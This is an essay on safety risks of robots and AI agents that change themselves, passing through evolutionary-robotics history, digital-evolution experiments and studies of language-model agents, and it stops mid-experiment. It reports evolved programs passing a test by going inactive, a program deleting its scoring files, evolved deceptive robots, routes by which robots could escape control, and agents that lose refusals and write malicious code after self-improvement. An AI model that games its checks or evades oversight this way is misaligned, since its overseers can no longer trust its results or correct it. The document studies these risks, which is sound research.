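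When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person can catch it before it affects anything physical, but a robot acts without that check. If the robot's software is fixed, what engineers learn about it continues to apply, except as its parts wear out. When a chatbot changes its own software, that knowledge goes out of date. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports harmful changes in software agents that altered their own model, memory, tools or workflow. A robot that changes its own software has both problems, since no person checks its actions first and what engineers learned about it goes out of date.

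Robots that act and evolve on their own exist as prototypes. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a self-evolving operating system for robots and other embodied agents and reports trials on more than 19 simulated and physical bodies.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a chatbot that cannot change itself causes one unit of lasting harm a year, that giving it a body makes each fault ten times as harmful, and that letting it change itself makes undetected faults ten times as common. Either change alone would raise the harm to ten units a year. Both together would raise it to 100 because the effects multiply, whereas adding the two increases would give only 19.

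Acting in the physical world and evolving pose a different kind of problem together only if one ability changes the effect of the other. Otherwise, a sceptic could say the combination is two familiar risks multiplied together. For example, having a body might make faults harder to find, or self-change might make damage harder to contain. Researchers have suggested several mechanisms for such interactions, some much more convincing than others.

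### Gaining resources and reshaping the surroundings

An agent that acts can obtain resources that keep it running. Suppose one warehouse robot learns to leave a job slightly early whenever a charger becomes free. It runs out of power less often than its neighbours and moves more boxes in a week, so the company copies its software to the other robots. Soon the whole fleet competes for chargers. Total output may fall, since part of the first robot's advantage came from keeping others waiting. A robot with fixed software could also hog a charger, but the habit would not spread through a fleet whose software never changed.

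The review *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* recommends that researchers who evolve robots explicitly record how much energy an agent takes in, how much it spends and how much it needs to keep operating. Ali Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, thinks machines could be dangerous without being highly intelligent. Bacteria and slime molds draw energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, and they did so long before anything on Earth could think. He considers machines developing this kind of agency a more plausible threat than superintelligence, but he also says that current systems pursue only the goals that people assign to them. A warehouse robot, for example, recharges because a company installed a charger and pays for the electricity.

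This mechanism also works without a body, as long as the agent can act on something it needs. Hendrycks suggests that AIs could allocate computing resources to create new AIs of their choosing. In the software experiment *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), an agent spreads through a simulated computer network until it holds as much space as it can or has broken the network, and then the researchers' program generates a new network. An agent with a body can also act on the chargers and spare parts it needs, though people can usually lock those up.

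An agent can also change the conditions that determine which variants succeed. Biologists call this niche construction, and the usual example is the beaver, which builds dams that create the ponds it is adapted to. Suppose the robots with the lower grip pack boxes so tightly that only a low grip can get them out. Robots with any other grip now drop more boxes, so the company stops copying them. The lower grip becomes standard even if another grip would have served the warehouse better.

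Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, describe the same effect on a larger scale. Once machines do most of the physical work in a sector, companies redesign the workspace to suit them, as they have already done in warehouses and ports. People then lose the practical knowledge needed to do the work or control it. The three compare this with the trouble urban planners now have reversing decades of development for cars.

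People rebuilt spaces to suit cars, which don't evolve by themselves, so most of this worry also applies to robots that don't change themselves. Self-change adds a feedback loop in which each rebuilt space favours the variants that prompted the rebuilding. The loop would be slow and fairly easy to see because it depends on construction, so it is a weaker candidate for a new kind of risk than the problems that arise when a robot learns.

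### Learning from physical failures

A robot that learns by trial and error makes its errors on real objects. Suppose it drops 5% of boxes with one grip and 10% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test, it has to lift about 435 boxes with each grip, and it will drop about 65 of them in total. A software agent comparing two ways of writing a program would need as many trials to detect the same difference in failure rates, but it can work on a copy of the program and delete the failures.

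A rollback, which restores an earlier version of software, returns the robot's software to last week's state but leaves the 65 boxes on the floor. If the robot was learning how close it can pass to people, the errors it needs to learn from are near misses and collisions. Alt and colleagues regard irreversibility as the most dangerous property of AI that acts physically. They point out that some harm comes later and indirectly, as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler, and that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm from an impact.

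Physical work involves a larger share of irreversible actions than software does, and few people would let a robot learn by trial and error which ones they are. There are exceptions, since nobody can undo a leaked password or a payment to a fraudster, while a robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can move it.

Learning also becomes less reliable when nobody resets the scene. In ordinary training, each attempt starts from the same prepared state. Rana and Singh point to recent work on what they call an embodied agent, which refines its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run without resets. In the warehouse, a box crushed in the morning would make the stacks above it lean in the afternoon. The robot might then wrongly attribute the leaning to its afternoon grip and store that as a lesson. The error would damage both the goods and the experience the robot learns from.

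Robots can make many of their mistakes in simulation, without damaging real objects. Nguyen and colleagues describe MimicGen, which turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new scenes and keeping the ones that worked when replayed. However, when a robot practises inside a learned model of the world, an error in that model may produce no visible failure. The robot then carries a confident but wrong update into the warehouse and fails there with real objects.

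### Testing a machine that keeps changing

A safety test shows how a system behaves under stated conditions. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out that when a system produces descendants that inherit its traits, the rules of reproduction also help determine how those descendants behave. A test of the parent is therefore weaker evidence about the descendants than about the parent.

The cost of this depends on how many trials a test needs. If a robot fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is

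(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. After 100, it could be as high as 3%. A robot that makes 1,000 lifts a day could average up to one failure a day at the first rate and 30 at the second.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each trial takes two minutes, including the time to reset everything. The longer test takes 100 hours and the shorter one a little over three. A company that sells a robot that doesn't change runs the long test once. If the robot changes itself every night, the company has time only for the short one. Giving the long test to each of 100 successive versions would occupy one robot for about 14 months. The company could spread the trials over many robots, but each would still need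 floor space, boxes and something to stand in for the workers. A company testing a software agent could run thousands of trials at once on rented computers.

The other half of the problem is that small risks add up over many updates. If each update has an independent 1% chance of removing a particular safety behaviour, the chance that at least one of 100 updates has done so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

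If each nightly update independently had a 1% chance of removing a safe behavior, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 97% after a year. Nobody has measured the 1% for a working robot. The updates may also not be independent, since one can restore what another removed, or many can push in the same direction. If a check after each update caught nine out of ten losses, the chance over 100 updates would fall from about 63% to about 10%.

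How well such a check works depends on the kind of loss. If a robot has completely stopped braking for people, a single trial with a dummy in the aisle reveals it. If its rate of failing to brake has risen from once in 1,000 times to once in 100, testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If it still brakes for adults but no longer for children, a test without a child-sized dummy misses the problem. Alt and colleagues add that many dangerous situations would be unethical to stage with real people. They also expect advanced robots to recognise simulated tests, which could make good behaviour in a simulator a poor guide to behaviour in a hospital.

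An update can remove a safety behaviour without anyone intending it. Training a neural network on new examples can overwrite what it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a safety problem as well as a learning problem, because an update can improve a robot's average performance while erasing a rarely used behaviour. They propose measuring a forgetting rate, which is the difference between a robot's best past performance and its present performance on each skill, averaged over all skills.

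An average forgetting rate can hide the loss of a safety-critical skill. If a robot has 50 skills and completely loses one, the rate is 2%, whether the lost skill was folding a towel or stopping for a person. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a separate safety-regression rate, the share of versions that fall outside the safety limits. They also warn that a robot that changes itself may partly choose its own tasks, so it can score well on a fixed test by avoiding whatever it does badly.

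Medical regulators face a related problem even without robots. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* argues that they designed their regulatory systems for technologies with fixed performance, and that these systems cannot keep up with AI that keeps changing after approval. AI that changes itself therefore needs retesting even if it has no body. Having a body makes each test slower and each missed fault more harmful, which is the clearest case of the two abilities making each other's risks worse.

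### Shared updates and worn parts

Some experts think software agents are the greater danger. The roboticist Raja Chatila, interviewed in Orange's *Agent-based AI*, observes that a robot that breaks a machine in a factory does local damage, while programs acting in the digital world can do damage worldwide. His contrast holds for a single robot that learns by itself, but less so for a fleet whose members share what they learn.

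Suppose one robot in a fleet of 1,000 develops a new grip that fails once in 10,000 lifts. At 1,000 lifts a day, that robot drops a box about every ten days. If the whole fleet copies the grip overnight, it drops about 100 boxes a day. A fleet whose software doesn't change can also share a fault, but its developer had the chance to test the software before delivery. In a fleet that changes itself, a fault can appear and spread between one working day and the next.

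Sharing also makes faults easier to notice, since a hundred dropped boxes on the first day are much more obvious than one every ten days. If the company forbids sharing, it soon has 1,000 different machines to test instead of one. Whether sharing is safer depends largely on how quickly the company can stop the fleet. According to Alt and colleagues, stopping it may require physical visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while a permanent network connection to every robot creates security and privacy problems.

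*Your Agent May Misevolve* lists four routes to misevolution, through an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth, body drift, which only affects embodied systems. A robot usually checks a new movement against a description of its own body, and that description can be corrupted or can become outdated as the body wears.

Suppose the software's description puts the gripper's limit at 12 kg, but the rubber pads have worn down and it now holds only 9 kg. The robot devises a faster way to lift 10 kg boxes and tests it in simulation. The lift succeeds there, so the robot stores the method, but on the warehouse floor the box falls. A second or third check that relied on the same description would have made the same mistake. The two different gates protected against evasive copies only because they failed in different ways.

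A fixed robot also drops boxes when its pads wear down, but it does not use the false description to approve new behaviour. Self-change is therefore a cause of the problem, but it is also the most obvious remedy, because a robot that can update the description copes better with wear than one that can't. Feng and colleagues report that robots can already recalibrate themselves and recover from damage to some extent, though not yet reliably outside the laboratory.

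Software agents can also rely on outdated descriptions. For example, a web-browsing agent may do so after a shop redesigns its checkout page. But that description concerns something outside the agent, and the shop's programmers know what they changed. A robot's description of its own body can become outdated as a wrist joint wears. Nobody decides how the joint wears, and the robot can detect the change only through sensors that also wear out.

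### Second-order engineering

Gusztáv Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, has spent much of his career trying to make robots evolve physically. Rijcken describes a project that Eiben began with British colleagues in 2018 to build an "EvoSphere", a habitat in which robots reproduce and evolve. In such a system, each robot has a digital specification that serves as its DNA. A computer mixes the specifications of two successful robots or randomly changes the specification of one. Printers and robot arms then build the new robot and load its software.

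*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) uses the term second-order engineering for designing a process that designs robots. People have less influence over the final machine this way than when they design it directly. An engineer who dislikes one robot's behaviour can fix that robot, but the process may produce the same behaviour again. Safety assessment must therefore cover the robots the process could produce as well as those that exist now.

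They distinguish three risks:

- **Multiplication.** Robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. The comparison is with locusts, which are harmless individually.
- **Maladaptation.** Selection for a task produces behaviour that serves the task and harms people. Robots selected for gathering building material might take stones from houses, or cut up car tyres for the rubber.
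- **Domination.** Robots become so capable and so reliable that they end up arranging people's lives, much as a parent does for a child. Nobody need suffer physical harm, but people lose some of their autonomy.

None of these risks requires human-level intelligence, except perhaps domination. Eiben and colleagues think that animal-level intelligence would be enough for serious harm, because the robots have physical strength and could cooperate as ants and wasps do.

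Multiplication, domination and maladaptation depend to different degrees on the combination of acting and evolving. Multiplication requires machines that build machines, so it is the most distant risk. Domination hardly requires evolution, since people could hand over their decisions to a fixed system they trusted. Maladaptation fits the combination best. It requires only that selection favors performance on the task and ignores side effects, as when the warehouse company counted boxes and the robots began working closer to people. This can happen through copying software among robots that already exist.

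Eiben and colleagues also consider how evolving robots might escape human control. They call reproduction outside the official facility very unlikely and think it more realistic that robots would evolve to stop sharing their operating data. A third possibility is that robots evolve features that appeal to people. If people like big eyes or pleasant sounds, they may give robots that have them extra energy or hesitate to switch them off, and these features would then spread without any robot planning it.

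The experiments in this field are some way from that. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* stresses that evolutionary robotics models artificial selection, not natural selection, and that many studies evolve only the control software for a body of fixed design. In Müller and colleagues' terms, the researchers are breeders. VU Amsterdam reports that Eiben's laboratory builds every robot in one central "birth clinic" so that the robots cannot reproduce by themselves.

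### Objections from hardware

Copying a robot takes much longer than copying a program because each robot has to be manufactured. Eiben and colleagues reported that, as of 2021, no 3D printer could make a working robot complete with processor, battery, sensors and motors, so even an automated facility needed a stock of ready-made components. They still expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously to appear within a decade. According to Feng and colleagues, some systems can rearrange a robot's modules within an existing design, but creating a new kind of body remains largely unrealised because new hardware takes so long to design, build and validate.

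This objection rules out multiplication as a near-term risk. It is much weaker against the other mechanisms, because evolution doesn't require a growing population. A variant can spread from ten robots to most of the 1,000 without anyone building another machine, as the lower grip did. Forgetting, shared faults and body drift don't require new hardware either.

Physical trials are slow, which limits both how much robots can evolve and how thoroughly people can test them. A robot that makes 1,000 lifts a day tries far fewer variants than a program that runs a million times an hour, so a rare and dangerous variant is less likely to turn up. But testers can also run few physical trials, so they can check less of what the robot might do. Simulation allows more trials for both purposes, but it makes both the robot's evolution and the tests depend on the simulator's accuracy.

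Robots also need batteries, chips and spare parts, and a lineage cut off from these would stop working when its joints wore out. Alt and colleagues note that fleets require factories, supply chains and service networks, which favour a few very large companies. They regard this as a danger because it concentrates economic power. It also means that people keep strong control over which robots survive, and that a regulator has only a few owners to watch. For now, this makes the ecosystem scenario much less plausible for robots than for software. Robots competing for chargers could still waste a company's electricity, but they would be unlikely to escape the company's control.

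These limits all apply to agents with bodies of their own. A software agent that orders deliveries, sets a factory's machines or sends instructions to drivers also moves material things, but it can copy and change itself at the speed of software. Alt and colleagues exclude systems that act through people from their definition of physical AI, as does most of the robotics literature, which leaves out the systems that hardware constrains least. People can also constrain these systems, since a driver can refuse an absurd order, but only if the driver recognizes that it is absurd.

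### Continual learning under a new name

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish self-evolution from continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from a changing stream of data. They argue that continual learning mainly changes a model's internal parameters, while a self-evolving robot may also change its library of skills, its planning and its body. This responds to a possible objection that "self-evolution" is a more alarming name for an old engineering problem, since researchers have long studied continual learning and have methods to reduce catastrophic forgetting.

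The critic has a good case on forgetting and repeated testing. Both problems arise in any robot that keeps learning, evolving or not, and engineers would do well to use existing methods to address them. But the problems may still be unsolved. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly protects safety-critical skills from later updates, and they found no benchmark for robots that change while their surroundings and bodies change too.

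Research on continual learning does not usually cover selection among copies or changes to the standards a robot uses to judge its own changes. Selection can shift the behaviour of a whole fleet even if no single robot learns anything. A warehouse robot that lowers the number of trials it requires for a new grip still passes every test of its existing skills, because it has forgotten nothing. Feng and colleagues include such changes to evaluation criteria in what they call model self-evolution, which they describe as the least mature part of their scheme, with little evidence so far from robots that learn while they act.

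## Experiments with evolving programs and evolving robots

For more than thirty years, researchers have used computers to study what selection does when nobody steers it closely. Their set-ups resemble the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In artificial selection, a researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each variant, and the computer copies the highest scorers with small random changes. In the digital version of natural selection, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. No formula scores them, and those that leave the most copies become common. Similar experiments with robots are much harder, because someone or something has to build each new variant.

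### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to create life in a computer, not just simulate it. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his system, Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and placed it in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program found the markers at its beginning and end and used them to calculate its length. It then reserved a free block of that length and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then started to run as a separate program.

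Tierra gives each program a short turn on the processor. When memory is about 80% full, a routine Ray named the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that have made many errors. Variation comes from random faults, including copying errors that flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

Programs in Tierra cannot overwrite each other, but they can run each other's code, so a single flipped bit can create a parasite. In Ray's original program, the marker 1100 shows where the copying routine starts, and 1110 shows where the program ends. If a flipped bit turns the first marker into the second, the program measures itself as only 45 instructions long, and its offspring lack the copying routine. When one of these offspring tries to run the routine, the system searches nearby memory for 1100 and may find it in a neighbour. The offspring then uses the neighbour's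 routine to copy itself.

Ray wrote no rule that favoured parasites, but if every program gets an equal turn, a parasite reproduces sooner because copying its 45 instructions takes less processor time than copying 80.

A full memory held about 375 programs, and each needed to execute about 800 instructions to reproduce, so one generation took roughly 300,000 instructions. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, perhaps ten to twenty generations. Parasitism needed only one changed bit, so its early appearance is weak evidence about complex traits such as the drive for dominance that Boudry discusses. But programs can start to exploit their neighbours very quickly if the environment allows it.

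Other programs then became immune to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around the immunity. Later, "hyper-parasites" appeared. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite then made copies of the hyper-parasite instead of itself. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved next, and cheaters then invaded the groups.

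Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer, a simulated machine inside a real one, so that his programs were only data to the real machine. He feared that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. He also doubted that real machine code could evolve much, since almost any random change to it produces a program that doesn't work. He therefore designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutations. Much of the speed of evolution in Tierra comes from that design, and ordinary software would probably evolve far more slowly through random errors.

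### A test that selected for evasion

Avida, a later platform of the same type, also runs programs that copy themselves, but it rewards those that carry out certain computing tasks by running them faster, so they reproduce sooner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers. He was studying how programs withstand high mutation rates, so he wanted to remove the speed advantage.

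Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have kept the rate of reproduction from rising, and at first it did, but then the rate began to climb again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some variants had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The test therefore recorded no reproduction, and they passed. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they reproduced faster than their parents. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

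Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the speed still rose, because some programs now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, its unmutated descendants were not tested. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each lineage in the main population and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

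These programs evolved to pass the test without any model of it or wish to pass it. The earlier calculation about imperfect gates required an evader at the start, but here random mutation produced one and the gate selected for it. The same could happen at a company that tests every new version of its warehouse robot with the same dummy in the same aisle, provided that the versions vary enough and the company copies the most productive ones. Ofria's solution also suggests that monitoring systems while they work can catch what a separate test misses. However, a fast program in Avida does no harm before it is deleted, whereas a robot may already have hurt someone by the time monitoring catches it.

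However, monitoring that examines only improved versions can miss steps toward a new ability. In another Avida experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how programs evolve the complex ability to decide whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half the populations evolved this ability. In several of them, some mutations along the way made the programs worse, and two of these mutations cut fitness by half.

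Selection can also stop a system from changing. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero, because most mutations do harm in the short run. The populations then could no longer adapt. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be the slower rule, F, changing the settings until the robot stopped learning. An agent that picks its changes deliberately has less reason to stop changing, since its changes need not be harmful on average.

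### Criteria taken literally

A researcher defines success with a fitness function, but variants may satisfy it in ways the researcher didn't intend. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or move like snakes. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault at the end. The fitness function rewarded speed from any source, and a tall body has potential energy that becomes speed as it falls. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

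GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution, scoring each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another trial, the score depended on how closely the output matched target answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

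The case of the deleted files matters most for agents that act, because the candidate program raised its score by deleting files used to measure it. It could do so only because it had permission to. Restricting its permissions would have prevented this particular failure, regardless of the fitness function.

Restrictions on a robot's body can also fail. In an experiment with a robot arm, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close on command, and expected the arm to only push the box around. The algorithm found a way for the arm to strike the box so that the impact forced the gripper's fingers open and left the box held between them.

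Competition between robots can also produce deception. In experiments with real and simulated robots, small wheeled robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison, both represented by red lights that looked the same from a distance. Each robot also had a blue light. Some robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to show blue at the poison. Boudry's condition for real deception, that it must help the deceiver survive or reproduce, plausibly holds here, because the experimenters chose the parents of the next generation by their scores. The deception evolved without training on human writing or any intention to deceive, because robots benefited from their rivals' errors.

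Contests over a resource can have a similar effect. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes another of Sims's experiments, in which pairs of simulated creatures competed for control of a cube. Some succeeded by covering the cube with a body segment too heavy for the opponent to move.

The collection doesn't show how common such results are, because its organisers asked for surprising stories and chose 32 from the work of more than 50 researchers. Nobody sent in the runs in which evolution produced what the researcher wanted. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

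Most of the stories end with a successful repair, usually after someone had looked at the behaviour as well as the score. In one exception, a group of physicists wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at a single point. After they corrected their model, the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Simulated and real selection

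Variants can also exploit errors in the simulator that scores them. In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt evolved control programs for the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as no stress. On a real carrier, these programs would have subjected the aircraft and its pilot to that force.

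Selection in real hardware avoids this problem, but it can produce designs that work only on the hardware and in the conditions in which they evolved. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. It also needed components that weren't connected to the rest of the circuit, apparently because of faint electromagnetic effects. A behaviour that evolves on one robot may similarly depend on that robot's worn joint or slightly bent finger, and may fail when a company copies it to a fleet.

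### From a specification to a robot

To evolve whole robots, researchers need information that can vary and be inherited, and a way to build a robot from it. Biologists call an organism's inherited information its genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop from it its phenotype. In robot evolution, the genotype is the digital specification and the phenotype is the working robot.

Eiben and colleagues describe a genotype that lists the shapes of the parts to print, the type and position of each ready-made component, and the software that will control the body. In Eiben's EvoSphere, printers and robot arms are meant to build the robot from this genotype without human help.

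Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, sort experiments by whether the evolution and its product are digital or physical. A robot that is designed by evolution in a computer and then built is a physical product of a digital process. In fully physical evolution, every generation includes building and testing real machines. The main projects since 2000 have moved towards fully physical evolution in stages.

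| Project | What the robots inherited | What people did by hand | Where selection took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM (2000) | Body plan and control network | Fitted the motors | In simulation |
| Molecubes (2005) | Nothing that could vary | Supplied new cubes | Nowhere |
| Tadro (2012) | Two properties of the tail | Made the tails | In a water tank |
| Modular robots (2015) | A genetically encoded design | Part of the construction | On real robots |
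| Robot Baby (2016) | A genetically encoded design | Probably much of the assembly | The aim was to demonstrate reproduction |
| Autonomous Robot Evolution (from 2019) | A genetically encoded design | Supplied ready-made components | Possible among robots that share an environment |

In the GOLEM project, described in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Lipson and Pollack started with 200 empty designs. Random changes added bars, motors and artificial neurons, and the fitness function measured how far a simulated machine moved during 12 cycles of its control network. After 300 to 600 generations, they printed three of the successful designs in plastic, snapped in the motors and ran the evolved networks.

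One machine moved 38.4 cm, almost exactly as far as in simulation. The other two fell short because their limbs slipped on the real floor. After an adjustment for their smaller size, they moved 22.5 cm instead of 59.6 cm, and 23.4 cm instead of 85.1 cm. The machine with the lowest simulated score therefore went farthest in reality. Selection had favoured designs that depended on the simulator's unrealistic friction.

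Lipson and Pollack practically had to use simulation. The run took about 100,000 evaluations, and the quickest of the three bodies took 12 hours to print. At that rate, printing every candidate on one machine would have taken about 137 years.

Unlike GOLEM's robots, which evolved but couldn't reproduce themselves, the robots in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) reproduced without evolving. Each robot was a stack of cubes, called Molecubes, that could build another stack like itself. Weiss, in Science News, described each cube as the size of a fist, with a small processor, a motor, electromagnets and two halves that swivel against each other. According to The Engineer's *Replicating robots*, every cube also held the complete program for replication.

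The replica was identical to the original, so there was no variation for selection to act on. The robots also depended heavily on their surroundings. They drew power from contacts in the table and, as The Engineer reported, could not replicate unless the experimenters "fed" them more cubes. A stack of Molecubes could assemble a copy of itself but couldn't make a motor, and most of the difficult manufacturing had taken place before the experiment began.

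The biologist John Long and his team used swimming robots called Tadros to study why early fish evolved backbones. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, each robot inherited a tail length and a stiffness for the tail's material. Three robots swam towards a light in a water tank and earned points for swimming fast, reaching the light quickly, circling it tightly and wobbling little. The team then made the next generation's tails by hand from gelatine and flexible glue.

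Selection in Tadro was based on real swimming, so simulator errors could not affect it. But ten generations of three robots make only about 30 trials, compared with GOLEM's 100,000. Published accounts of the set-up also differ, since Eiben and colleagues list Tadro among systems that had no sensors and ran one robot at a time. The results supported the idea that a stiffer tail improves swimming, but did not establish the conditions under which backbones would evolve.

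**Modular robots and Robot Baby.** In 2015, a facility in Cambridge partly automated the construction of modular robots from genetic specifications. Researchers built and tested successive generations in real hardware, but only one robot existed at a time, so the robots could not compete or interact. The Robot Baby project of 2016 placed newly built robots in the same environment as the existing ones. It showed that robots with a genetic specification could produce offspring that way, which is still far from adapting over many generations. The robots in both projects had no sensors, so they could not respond to a person in their path.

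From 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project combined robots with sensors, a shared environment and hands-free construction in a facility in Bristol. Only the assembly is hands-free, since people still have to restock the ready-made components and presumably maintain the printers and arms. Someone must also decide which components the specification can use, which limits the bodies that can evolve.

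In 2012, Eiben and colleagues found no technology that let machines reproduce their own complex working parts, and that was still true in 2021. *Morphological Evolution* lists closing the reproduction loop in physical robots as one of the field's grand challenges. Assembly has become much more automated since GOLEM, whose motors were snapped in by hand, but components are still manufactured outside the loop.

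### How far the results apply to language-model agents

Badly chosen criteria probably cause similar failures in modern AI, because these failures don't depend on tiny programs or simulated blocks. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q*bert, with the game's score as the criterion. The network found a sequence of moves that triggered a previously unknown bug, which kept it on the first level while its score climbed without limit. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues connect such cases to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Reward hacking can also happen in ordinary training, which doesn't need a population or reproduction.

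The experiments are a much poorer guide to how agents built on large language models would evolve. *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* stresses that the value of a model system depends on being clear about what it represents and what it leaves out. Tierra represents competition for processor time quite well, but it leaves out any ability to read and understand the code that is changing.

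Variation in Tierra comes from random bit flips, most of which are useless or harmful, whereas a language model can propose a change for a reason and test it before keeping it. Ray's worry about brittle machine code also applies less to an agent's prompts and notes, because a sentence with one word changed usually still makes sense. Useful variants may therefore be much more common than in Tierra. But each trial takes far more computing than the 800 or so simple instructions a Tierra program needs to reproduce, and usually only the prompts and notes change, not the underlying model.

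Some of these differences would speed up evolution and others would slow it down, so nobody can apply a rate of evolution from Tierra or Avida to such agents.

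## Experiments with software agents that rewrite or copy themselves

Researchers have therefore begun to directly test agents built on language models. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a study led by Shuai Shao and Qihan Ren at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports the broadest set of tests so far. They use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways, and they looked for it in agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow.

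In most of the tests, researchers gave an agent a set of harmful requests and counted how many it refused. They then let it improve itself on ordinary work, such as repairing software, and gave it the same requests again. Nobody attacked the agent in between, so any loss of safety was a side effect of learning to do the work better.

### Practice that weakens refusals

An agent can change its model by training on exercises it sets itself. In a method called Absolute-Zero, one language model writes short programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model receives rewards for correct answers and for writing puzzles it can learn from. Training uses these rewards to adjust the model's parameters, without any examples supplied by people.

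Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after this training. They tested the models on several collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench (400 requests) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). All four models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the smaller models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

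The puzzles contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that later training of any kind can wear away safety training, because developers usually add it late and it may change a model only superficially. This would be an example of catastrophic forgetting, which can also erase a robot's rarely used skills. But two of the four models were "base" models, which developers release before most of that late training, so they had learned fewer refusals that they could forget.

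Two other systems are a cleaner test because their models had already had such training. In the first, AgentGen, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on planning tasks in computer-generated environments and then did worse on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases. According to Li and colleagues, no agent passes 60% of that benchmark's evaluations, so the planning training reduced a level of safety that was already low.

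The second system, SEAgent, operates a computer. A tutor program sets it harder exercises as it improves. Before training, SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

### How a good record can teach a bad habit

Agents can also change without any training, by storing lessons in memory. Shao and colleagues let a programming agent called SE-Agent work through 50 software problems three times and write down the strategies that had succeeded. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software. Without the memory, the agent refused 159 of them and wrote working malicious code for one. With the memory, it refused 87 and wrote working malicious code for 33. (The other 40 answers were neither refusals nor successes.)

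Differences in the prompts may explain part of this drop. The prompt for the agent without memory described it only as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt for the agent with memory also included encouragement to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the task. A fairer comparison would have given both agents the same encouragement.

A second experiment shows more clearly how a record of successes can teach a harmful shortcut. One language model ran customer service for an imaginary shop, and others played the customers. Each round went as follows:

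1. A simulated customer described a problem or asked about the shop's policies. Its instructions told it not to ask for a refund itself.
2. The agent saw the request, a list of possible actions, the past success rate of each action, and examples of earlier successes and failures.
3. It chose an action, such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund, and wrote a reply.
4. Another model scored the reply from the customer's point of view.
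5. The score and comments went into the agent's memory, and the next customer arrived.

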